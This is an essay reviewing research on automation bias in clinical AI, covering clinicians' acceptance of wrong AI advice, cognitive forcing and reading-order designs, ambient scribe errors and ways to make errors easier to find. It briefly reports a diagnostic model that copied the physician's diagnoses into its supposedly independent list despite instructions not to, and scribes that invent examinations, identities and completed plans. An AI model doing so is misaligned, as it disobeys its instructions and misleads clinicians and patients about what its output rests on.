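In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy* (2020), a survey that used a real melanoma classifier, dermatologists switched to the classifier's correct answer in 46% of the cases they had first got wrong.

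The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues also underused AI, often overriding its accurate probabilities. The researchers propose assigning each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, instead of always showing the radiologist the AI's prediction. This would avoid the effort of checking and the waste of good advice. But no radiologist could override the AI on the cases assigned to it, so all its errors there would stand. The proposal makes sense only if somebody can tell in advance which cases the AI handles better and the hospital is willing to let it decide them alone.

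Open-ended diagnosis seems to have the same problem. Sánchez describes a randomised trial where physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed good answers, and others may never have asked the model the question that would have produced one.

### Accepting advice despite lower trust

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) studied 59 nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each participant read 21 short cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. After every case, participants learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points.

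Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations, or half, and rejected about one in six correct ones. Before learning which recommendations were wrong, they rated their trust in the wrong ones 0.77 points lower than in the correct ones, on a seven-point scale. So they had some sense that the wrong advice was worse, but often accepted it anyway. Choudhury and colleagues caution that this is a pattern in the averages and doesn't show that anyone recognised a particular error before accepting it.

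The study is a small pilot, and the researchers didn't verify participants' credentials or set out to test whether nurses can diagnose these patients independently. Its most useful lesson is that designers who measure clinicians' distrust of a tool's bad output can't assume that clinicians will reject it. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on self-reports.

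### What moves the rate

Experienced clinicians are usually less likely to accept wrong AI output when reading images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. In the simulation with radiology residents, the wrong risk estimates mostly misled those early in their training.

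Janhonen and colleagues' conclusion that experts are no better protected than amateurs therefore seems too strong, at least for scans. But experience doesn't protect clinicians completely, as the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study and the NHS readers show. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a pilot study of mammogram reading, found that errors didn't differ significantly by experience.

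Knowledge of the task may matter more than years in practice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021) surveyed 50 GPs, who assessed skin lesions with advice from a fictitious AI. Correct advice raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, only 10% of them correctly disagreed with it, and GPs who knew some dermatology did better.

Wrong advice is probably harder to recognise on difficult cases. In Choudhury and colleagues' study, people trusted the AI less on cases they found harder, but on those cases their trust also differed less between right and wrong recommendations. The analysis was exploratory, and it measured trust rather than whether people accepted the recommendations.

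The evidence on **time pressure** is weak. Half of Choudhury and colleagues' participants had 45 seconds per case, and the others had no limit. Among the decisions participants recorded, the timed group accepted 54% of wrong recommendations and the untimed group 49%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the time limit because the groups also saw different cases and differed in experience. In the timed group, 25 of 34 people had more than ten years' experience, compared with 13 of 34 in the untimed group.

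Lyell and Coiera point to the difficulty of checking advice, which they call **verification complexity**. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that people are more likely to defer to an output when it is harder to corroborate independently. This fits the maze results and one reading of the mammogram results, in which a false mark is quick to check and a missed cancer is not. The link is a correlation and may not be causal, because advice that is hard to check often concerns cases that are hard to judge.

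**How often the AI is wrong** should also matter, but none of these experiments varied it. In most of them, between a fifth and just over half of the outputs were wrong, because researchers need enough errors to count. When 22% of drafts contain errors, as in Biro and colleagues' study, the two-stage model implies that a clinician should check if she values an uncorrected error at more than about four minutes of her time. At an error rate of 5%, the threshold rises to 17 minutes. If the model is right, clinicians will check less in ordinary practice than in these experiments. But frequent errors aren't enough to make people careful. Choudhury and colleagues' participants saw an AI fail more than half the time, with feedback after each failure, and still accepted half of its wrong advice.

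### Simulated systems and older models

Researchers simulated the AI in many of these studies, which lets them control the errors, including how obvious they are, but may change how people respond. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram categories by one step to make the errors plausible. A larger shift would presumably have fooled fewer people.

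Simulated errors can also occur in any case, easy or hard, but a real system's errors may cluster in unusual or ambiguous cases, where clinicians are more likely to need help.

The real systems in these studies are also dated. Jabbour and colleagues ran their survey between April 2022 and January 2023. Choudhury and colleagues collected responses in 2025, but they used GPT-4 to write the cases and recommendations. Newer models probably make fewer and more convincing errors, and both changes would make the remaining errors harder to catch. But newer models may also be better at citing evidence for their output, which could make checking easier. The older percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often clinicians would let a current product's errors stand, even if clinicians' habits persist.

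### Does the cost of correction explain these results?

Most of these experiments can't show that clinicians let errors stand because fixing them takes too much work. They varied whether the advice was right but not how much effort it took to reject, and in several of them rejecting it took almost no effort.

| Study | To let the error stand | To override it after noticing it |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Choose the suggested category | Choose another category |
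| Jabbour and colleagues | Follow the AI's prediction | Give a different judgement |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Choose "accept" | Choose "reject" |
| Küper and colleagues | Move the slider towards the AI's rating | Leave the slider alone |
| Biro and colleagues | Send the draft | Rewrite the wrong part, then send |

In the first three studies, a clinician who noticed an error could override the AI's output about as quickly as accept it. The effort of correcting the output therefore can't explain why clinicians let so many errors stand. The cause must come before correction, in the effort of checking or in how people weighed the evidence.

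In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists may have changed so few answers partly because keeping their own took no effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because the GPs also gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice, and most of them still failed to reject that advice when it was wrong.

Jabbour and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the effort that checking takes, because they randomly assigned clinicians to see explanations or not. The explanations contained evidence of the bias but didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. This counts against the idea that people will catch errors whenever the evidence is on the screen. The result is still consistent with the view that people miss errors because checking takes effort, since a clinician had to work out what a highlighted area of bone implied about the model, much as the maze participants had to trace the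 written directions.

The study by Biro and colleagues comes closest to the conditions in which the effort of correction could matter, since its doctors could send a draft far faster than they could fix one. But it didn't compare easy-to-fix drafts with hard-to-fix ones. To isolate the effect of effort, researchers would have to put the same errors in the same drafts and change only the number of steps a correction takes. They would also need to find out whether each doctor had noticed the error, since a quicker way to correct it helps only those who had.

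## When to show the AI's answer and how much effort to ask before acceptance

Clinicians may be more likely to notice an AI's error if they reach their own answer before seeing the AI's. In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists answered before they saw the AI's advice, and they seldom gave up a correct answer. Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had the AI's suggestion while they read the images, and they were usually wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the order mattered, but other researchers have varied the order on purpose.

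### Five times to show the answer

Showing the AI's answer at the start adds no time, and the clinician can build on it. The risk is anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees pulls her own judgement towards it. A doctor who sees "likely pneumonia" when she opens a case may spend her time looking for pneumonia. Showing the answer first suits outputs that are meant to save labour, such as notes and contours.

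The clinician can instead record her own answer before seeing the AI's, then revise hers if she chooses. A wrong suggestion then conflicts with something she has already thought through, which gives her a reason to look again. This order suits diagnosis because she has to think about the case anyway, so most of the extra time goes to writing down her answer and reconsidering it.

With a drafted note, though, the clinician would have to write her own note first, and after several minutes of typing she would have no use for the draft. Drawing a contour by hand before seeing the software's version has the same problem. A designer could instead ask for only the most important facts. The doctor in the bisoprolol example might type "bisoprolol 2.5" as the patient leaves, which takes about five seconds, and the software could then warn her that the draft gives a different dose. This might also catch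 some omissions, such as an allergy that she typed but the draft left out.

The software can also withhold its answer until the clinician asks for it. This adds a click or two only when she wants the answer, so it suits second opinions on hard cases. It is a poor safeguard against her own mistakes, because a doctor who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

Clinicians who ask for an answer don't necessarily read it carefully either. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), researchers watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases. When the clinicians could use a language model as they liked, they mostly looked things up, scanned the reply for a single confirming cue and moved on. They engaged more deeply when the researchers changed the set-up, for instance by presenting the model as a specialist who needed a formal clinical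 note.

Delaying the AI's answer makes every clinician wait, in the hope that they will form their own view first. A 30-second delay on each of 60 outputs a day would take half an hour. A delay makes sense only for a small number of important cases, and only if the clinician has something to examine while waiting, such as a scan.

The last option is to collect the clinician's answer and show the AI's only if the two differ. Many prescribing alerts already work roughly this way: the doctor enters an order, and the software interrupts if it finds a problem. When the clinician and the AI agree, she has nothing extra to read. But she has to give her answer in a form the software can compare, such as a dose or a yes-or-no finding, and the software shows nothing when both make the same mistake. If Küper and colleagues had shown advice only on disagreement, their dermatologists would have seen it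 in roughly 36% of cases, and the AI would have been right in about 71% of those. In another 10% of cases both were wrong, and the absence of advice might have reassured the dermatologist.

### Three forcing designs tested on laypeople

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known experiment on cognitive forcing in AI-assisted decisions. They showed 199 online workers in the United States photographs of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in each meal and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. In a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrate.

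The researchers tested three forcing designs:

- On demand: participants saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: participants answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: participants saw the message "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared.

Two comparison designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. Some participants worked without AI. The table groups the designs and gives the results for picking the right ingredient to remove.

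| | No AI | Shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people who used it still did much worse on these meals than people who had no AI. It also didn't improve overall accuracy. By my rough arithmetic from the averages, participants in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. The researchers didn't test this difference, but it suggests that the extra scepticism led participants to reject some good advice.

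The researchers found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. The study was too small to show that they work equally well, but if they do, a designer might as well choose a button over a 30-second wait.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also rated them slightly lower on trust and on wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, which is clearer evidence of a trade-off. A hospital that chose tools by user satisfaction could therefore end up with the ones whose errors clinicians are least likely to catch.

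Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Forcing cut acceptance of the wrong ingredient from 77% to 57% in the high group and from 50% to 37% in the low group, though the drop in the low group wasn't statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly helps people who like to think hard. But both groups became significantly better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, by 21 percentage points in the high group and 17 in the low group, so the gap in benefit may be modest. The high group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the immediate ones, while the low group showed no such difference.

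*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested a gentler method, giving people only part of an explanation so that they had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 online participants looked for the shortest path through a network. In the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar in short texts, which is closer to checking a drafted note. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more, which matches the maze finding that people did better when they were shown the evidence than when they had to work for it.

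### Reading order in imaging

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to each read 40 X-rays of dogs and mark which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the radiologist-first group. The difference came mostly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists examined those more carefully regardless of what the AI had flagged.

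Answering before they saw the AI's answer made radiologists less likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers expected experts to agree most on certain findings, so the reference answers for those were the most reliable. On these findings, when the AI was wrong, the radiologist-first group was right 66% of the time and the AI-first group 62%. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall, the radiologist-first group was 90% accurate and the AI-first group 91%, both below the AI's 94%.

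The radiologists who went first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it. They called the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the AI-first group, and rated it lower for speed. Yet both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Reopening a finished case may feel slow even when it takes little time, and the easiest way to avoid it is to keep the first answer.

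### AI first or second in diagnosis

Physicians in a more recent trial were more willing to change their minds. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, asked 70 US physicians to diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own assessment with conventional resources, pasted it into the system and then revised or kept it. In both groups, the AI could compare its reasoning with the physician's and comment on the differences.

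| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Physicians scored 75% before they consulted the AI. The three-point difference between consulting the AI first and consulting it second could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect only a difference of ten points. But the AI-first group scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

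In the physician-first group, scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases after the AI's input and fell in 12, far more revision than Fogliato and colleagues saw. This may be partly because the physicians received a written critique of their own diagnoses, whereas the radiologists got flags and percentages. The physicians also had more to gain, since the AI alone scored nearly 90%.

When the physician went first in the trial, the AI appeared to anchor on the physician's answer, despite instructions not to. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. A second opinion that repeats the first is of little use for catching errors. The designer can avoid this by having the software generate its answer before it receives the clinician's,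 and hiding that answer until the clinician has answered.

Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors in the AI's output, so their trial can't show which order protects physicians better when the AI is wrong. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a language model raised the share of cases in which clinicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three from 37.2% to 57.5%, and it rarely led them to abandon a correct answer. But the comparison was with clinicians who had no AI, so it doesn't settle which order is better either.

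The most direct recent test with misleading advice comes from education. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to judge classroom scenarios before seeing AI recommendations, after seeing them, or without AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading, and judging first made trainees less susceptible to them. That group also had an extra review stage, so the order alone may not explain the benefit.

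Patients may have their own reasons to prefer that the doctor assess the case before seeing the AI's answer. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read about medical consultations were wary of doctors using AI for diagnosis, but not if the doctor had formed an independent assessment first. Their willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust did.

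### Showing evidence instead of an answer

Designers who hold back the AI's answer must still decide what to show in the meantime. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that cognitive forcing usually explains only the machine's preferred answer, so it gives people little help with the alternatives.

Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca have tested several designs that add friction, or deliberate effort, by giving clinicians evidence to interpret. In one study, 16 orthopaedic doctors each checked 18 spinal X-rays for fractures. After recording a diagnosis, they saw three similar past cases with known answers, two that supported their diagnosis and one that contradicted it. The software never gave its own answer. The doctors changed only 16 of 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 errors and introducing five. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which could be due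 to chance. The specialists accounted for the improvement, but the residents rated the tool more useful than the specialists did.

In a second study, 16 orthopaedic doctors saw the AI's answer and then two similar cases, one the AI had classified correctly and one it had got wrong. The researchers showed both cases to make the doctors question how far they could trust the AI on this kind of X-ray. The doctors changed about 4% of their decisions, more often for the worse, and some experienced doctors abandoned correct answers. Experienced doctors nevertheless rated the extra cases as more useful than junior doctors did. Making people doubt an answer doesn't help much if they can't judge from the evidence whether the doubt is justified.

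The Milano-Bicocca researchers and colleagues in Switzerland also asked 11 radiologists to compare two prototypes. One suggested a single diagnosis to accept or reject, and the other offered three or four possibilities with evidence for each. The radiologists thought the second would fit more easily into their work and rated the two about equally easy to use. These are preliminary opinions about a simulation with still images, and the researchers did not set out to measure accuracy. But the responses suggest that clinicians may tolerate extra effort if it resembles the reasoning they already do.

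### When every output takes longer

The main objection to cognitive forcing is that it adds effort to every case, although most outputs are right. Suppose a step takes ten seconds and a clinician handles 60 outputs a day, which adds ten minutes to her day. If stopping an error is worth 30 minutes of her time, after subtracting the time to fix it, the step is worthwhile when it helps her catch at least one extra error every three days.

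| | 5% of outputs wrong | 1% of outputs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 3 | 0.6 |
| Extra errors she must catch per day | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| As a share of all errors | 11% | 56% |
| As a share of the errors she now misses, if she already catches half | 22% | 111% |

At a 1% error rate, a clinician who already catches half the errors can't recover the ten minutes a day that the step takes, even if it helps her catch them all. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 16 percentage points. A step that did the same for clinicians would be worth ten minutes a day at a 5% error rate. At 1%, it would be worth it only if preventing each error was worth about an hour and three quarters of a clinician's time, which might well be true for a chemotherapy dose. The calculation also leaves out any good outputs that the step leads her to reject.

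A related objection is that clinicians will learn to click through the step, so that it still takes time and effort but no longer helps. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test this. Buçinca and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes and Everett and colleagues' an hour. But there are some warning signs. Even in a supervised, paid session, six of the 43 physicians whom Everett and colleagues asked to answer first didn't follow the instructions in every case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Everyone in the AI-first group complied. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the gap between the two groups' ratings of the AI's usefulness grew from less than 10 percentage points in the first five images to about 30 in the last five.

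*From Confidence to Checking* (Farahmandazad and Yoo, 2026) proposes an experiment on how forcing and explanations affect clinicians who disagree with an AI, but such a short experiment wouldn't show what happens after a year of daily use either.

### Asking for effort only where it pays

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing designs only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Suppose a designer can identify ten of the 60 daily outputs that together contain half of the errors. Adding the step only to those ten takes 100 seconds a day. At the 1% error rate, it is worth that time if it catches about 19% of the errors in those ten outputs, whereas a step on every output would have to catch 56% of all errors.

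Designers can choose which statements need an extra step before acceptance according to risk. The software might require that step when a draft changes a drug dose, but not when it describes how long a cough has lasted. The designer only has to identify the statements that could do the most harm, so this approach doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. Clinicians can also see why the extra step is required.

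Another way to choose which cases get an extra step is by the model's uncertainty. Fogliato and colleagues suggest setting the reading order by the AI's confidence and having radiologists start with the findings it is least sure about. They also consider asking for written reasons when a radiologist disagrees with a confident AI on a critical finding, though that would add effort to overriding the AI rather than to accepting it. Choosing cases by uncertainty works only if the model tends to be unsure when it is wrong. A confident error, like the low cancer estimate for an unusual patient, would get no extra step, and the clinician might take the missing step as a sign that the output is safe. Displaying the uncertainty may not be enough. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a warning when the AI was unsure did not do significantly better than those who saw only the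 explanation.

The designer could also apply the step to a random sample. Showing it on six of the 60 outputs would take one minute a day, but those six would contain only a tenth of the errors on average. At the 1% error rate, the step would therefore still have to catch 56% of the errors in the sample to justify the time it takes. Random selection would make the step less tiresome but no more efficient at catching errors. It could help in other ways, for example if unpredictable checks kept clinicians more alert on the other 54 outputs, or if careful reading of the sample gave the hospital a better estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

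## Making errors quick to find

Cognitive forcing makes clinicians think harder without making an output easier to check. The two-stage model implies that clinicians will check more often if each check takes less time. A designer can shorten checks by putting the evidence beside each statement, or by pointing the clinician to the statements most likely to be wrong or harmful. Knowing what kinds of error the software makes helps with both.

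### What ambient scribes get wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes, which produced 565 notes. The consultations were recordings with actor patients, simulated encounters and scripts that the researchers wrote. AI models did most of the auditing. One model searched every note twelve times, proposed 13,678 possible errors and discarded those it rated unimportant. Two models from different companies then tried to refute the remaining 5,898, and a third settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, some of them duplicates, in 177 notes (31.3%).

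| Kind of error | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the clinician stated |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | A patient whose name was inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Stated diagnosis left out | 53 | The note contains advice for gastroenteritis but no diagnosis |
| Plans or options recorded as done | 46 | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as already performed |
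| Invented dates | 44 | "Yesterday" becomes a specific calendar date |
| Examinations that never took place | 42 | The note of a telephone consultation contains physical findings |

All the missing diagnoses came from one product. The scribes also had no access to a patient record, which in many clinics would supply the name and sex. When invented identities and dates are excluded, 24.8% of notes still contained an error.

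The overall rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had one model judge the possible errors in 115 of the notes under two instructions. The model found errors in 28% of the notes when told to reject anything it could defensibly reject, and in 97% when told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. Two clinicians upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they reviewed, but they also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. The strict standard may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any suggested error they are shown.

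The researchers did the study at Composo, which sells AI evaluation tools, so they have an interest in buyers demanding audits like this one. They didn't test any of their own products, and they published their prompts and findings. For a designer, the kinds of error are more useful than the error rate because they show where a clinician should look. Most look plausible, so a quick read for anything odd would probably miss them, but the study didn't test what clinicians catch.

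### Links to the source

A scribe can link each sentence it drafts to the part of the transcript or the chart entry it came from, so that the doctor can click the sentence to see the source passage. By Kieras's figures, pointing, clicking and a routine mental step take 2.5 seconds, and reading a 20-word passage takes about five more. Checking 15 statements this way would take nearly two minutes, almost three times as long as reading a 160-word note. The links are therefore most useful when the doctor already doubts a statement. If the software prints the recorded words "two point five" next to "5 mg", she can notice the conflict without first doubting the dose.

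Links to the source expose statements that it contradicts. They can also expose invented statements, such as the examination findings from a telephone call, if the software leaves the link blank when it finds no source. If it always links to the closest passage, an invented statement may look well supported.

A link can also lead to the wrong evidence. The patient's chart still lists bisoprolol at 5 mg, so a link to the chart would seem to confirm the error in the note. In one of the consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the suggestion, but two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied. A link to the proposal alone would support the note, so the display should also include the next few sentences. If the software transcribed a word incorrectly, the transcript and the note will contain the same mistake, and only the audio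 can reveal it.

People seem to use evidence more when it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Two documents with relevant evidence were available in the same window. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Warren and colleagues report that 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies with links to outside websites. The tasks differed, so convenience may explain only part of the gap. Participants still accepted 36% of the wrong verdicts, and because everyone had the documents, the study can't show how many they would have accepted without them.

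Links didn't save time overall in one small pilot. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, with each section of text beside a matching chart. They found it easy to locate information, but the review took as long as before because they were responsible for the whole report and felt they had to check all of it. Links make each check quicker, but they reduce total time only if the clinician was already checking everything or can safely leave some of it unchecked.

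### Marks on doubtful passages

Software can try to mark the passages most likely to be wrong. One method uses a second model to score how well the source supports each sentence, and marks every sentence that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more errors, but setting it too high marks most of the page.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set the threshold using sample documents in which another AI model had already labelled the errors. They chose the threshold that produced the fewest marks while keeping the share of documents with an unmarked, unsupported sentence below a target. If n is the number of sample documents and m the number with at least one such miss, the rule is

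(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 100 sample documents and a target of 15%, the threshold may miss something in at most 14 of them. The guarantee holds on average for documents like the samples, so a hospital with different notes would have to set its own threshold.

On summaries of simulated consultations, the software marked 3.7 sentences per summary and caught about 88% of the unsupported ones. This implies that just over a quarter of the marked sentences were unsupported, as were about one in 150 of the unmarked sentences. On a small set of documents that clinicians also reviewed, the software marked 73 of the 83 sentences they had judged unsupported.

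This kind of mark exposes claims without a source, but a distorted claim can be harder to detect. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested three language models on clinical documents containing 9,184 expressions of diagnostic uncertainty and found that the models often preserved the original wording less than half the time. If "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", a checker that only looks for pneumonia in the source will find it and won't flag the change. The designer also has to make clear on the screen that a mark means the software may have misreported the doctor, while "possible" means the doctor isn't sure of the diagnosis.

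### When marks draw attention away

A clinician who sees three marked sentences may check those and assume that the rest is sound. Suppose she normally catches 80% of errors without help. With marks, she catches 95% of the marked errors, but the software marks only 60% of all errors. She therefore catches 57% of all errors from the marks, and must catch about 58% of the unmarked ones to reach her usual 80%. If she skims the unmarked text and catches fewer than that, the final note will contain more errors than it would have without the marks.

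The NHS mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study may have had this problem, since they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked than they had found without AI. Bedi and colleagues found no such effect for text, but their test was small. Three clinicians, all co-authors, completed 75 reviews, randomly assigned to show marks or not. They removed or rewrote 56% of unsupported sentences when the software showed marks and 47% when it didn't. But when marks were shown, they edited 51% of the marked errors and 58% of the unmarked ones, so the marks didn't draw them towards the marked errors or obviously away from the unmarked ones.

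Designers can reduce the risk that clinicians will assume unmarked text is correct by stating what the marks cover. A label such as "Three statements have no source in the transcript" implies less about the rest of the note than highlighting those statements without explanation. Designers can also mark every dose and allergy, including those the software rates as likely to be correct. The lack of a mark then means only that an error in that passage would probably do less harm.

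### Changes and high-risk facts

For a returning patient, the software can compare the draft with the previous note or medication list and show what has been added, removed or altered. This lets the doctor see unintended changes, such as the deletion of a drug she didn't ask to remove. The comparison can't reveal errors that were already in the old record, and it can't be made at a first visit because there is no earlier record to use.

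The display should also state when nothing has changed. In the bisoprolol error, the draft kept the old dose, so software that highlights only changes would leave it unmarked. A line above the "sign" button that reads "Medication changes today: none" would contradict the clinician's memory of changing the dose.

Fox and colleagues suggest that clinicians closely check five things before signing: allergies and medication, whether any recorded examination could have happened, the patient's identity, the diagnosis they gave the patient, and plans recorded as done. Because errors in these facts are the most likely to cause harm, the designer could list them in one panel, beside the recorded words that support them. One scribe in the study turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine. A doctor might miss that error in a paragraph but notice it in a list of three drugs.

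Suppose the panel takes 10 seconds to read, compared with 40 for the whole note, but reveals only half as many errors, so that d in the two-stage model falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Checking is then worth the time if the doctor considers an uncorrected error worse than losing 520 seconds, compared with 1,020 for reading the whole note. She will miss more errors than a doctor who reads everything, but she is more likely to check. This argument is based on where errors occur, and Fox and colleagues didn't test whether clinicians who look in those places catch more of them.

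The panel can't help with errors in the rest of the note. In one consultation, the clinician said that sudden weight gain should prompt urgent contact, but the scribe attached the warning to a routine booking instruction. A panel compiled from the finished note will also repeat the note's mistakes. If the software compiles the panel directly from the transcript instead, the panel and the note may disagree, which would give the doctor a reason to check.

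### Why explanations often fail

Clinicians usually can't find a sentence in the record that shows whether a prediction, such as a risk score, is right. Designers often offer an explanation instead, for instance by highlighting the words or measurements that most influenced the model.

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, tested highlighting on 200 online participants, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options, such as physician, surgeon or professor. They did some without help and others with an AI suggestion, which was right about 74% of the time. About half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against the AI's answer. The researchers measured each biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it when they had no AI.

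Participants accepted more wrong suggestions as the biographies became harder. Highlights reduced this on easy biographies, but the benefit shrank as difficulty increased and disappeared on the hardest ones, where highlights may have made people accept more wrong suggestions. The pattern was statistically significant for acceptance of wrong suggestions but not for accuracy. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with highlights did worse than people without AI, even on easy biographies.

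Suppose the AI labels a surgeon as a physician and highlights the words "hospital" and "patients" to explain its answer. A reader who already knows the person is a surgeon can see that these words fit either profession. Other readers learn which words the model used, but not whether they justify the answer. To find out, they have to work out the profession themselves, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

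An explanation helps only when checking it is easier than doing the task. The highlighted routes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes were easy to check because anyone could see when a route went through a wall. The mazes took effort to solve, but each had one clear answer. Many diagnoses are hard because the evidence supports several answers, and reading the explanation more carefully doesn't remove that ambiguity.

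Explanations can still expose some errors. If a sepsis score is high mainly because of a heart rate of 180, a nurse can check whether somebody mistyped it. A clinician may also recognise that a feature is irrelevant, though participants in Jabbour and colleagues' study mostly seem not to have used such clues. An explanation can't easily expose a wrong conclusion drawn from correct and relevant data, or show that the model never received a fact.

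People may also read written explanations instead of the evidence. Warren and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see an explanation of the AI's verdict, an explanation of its uncertainty, or neither.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39% | 32% | 36% |

The differences in acceptance could be due to chance. People with explanations did about as well as people without them, but no better. They also opened less evidence, which could be seen as a benefit. However, the same model wrote the verdict and the explanation, so it could always produce a fluent argument for a wrong verdict. People in a clinic might skip the evidence more often, since they may be busier and have more of it to read. It seems safer to show the evidence first and treat the explanation as a guide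 to it.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) presented a system that showed a patient's predicted risk over time and the factors behind it. Clinicians could click a factor to see the underlying measurements. Sixteen clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics reported less mental workload and more confidence with the system, but their accuracy was about the same as without it, and the total time didn't differ significantly. Senior clinicians explored the data more and took slightly longer. The lower workload is a benefit, but greater confidence without greater accuracy is not obviously good in a tool meant to expose errors.

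### Finding what isn't there

If a draft leaves out an allergy, there is no wrong sentence to link, mark or explain. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in three human-reviewed audits cited by Fox and colleagues, but only 23% in the Composo study, largely because its models rejected most suspected omissions as unimportant or a matter of judgement. Vendors' figures also depend on which omissions are counted. One vendor counts only major or critical missing information as a defect in its published capture rate of 90.2%.

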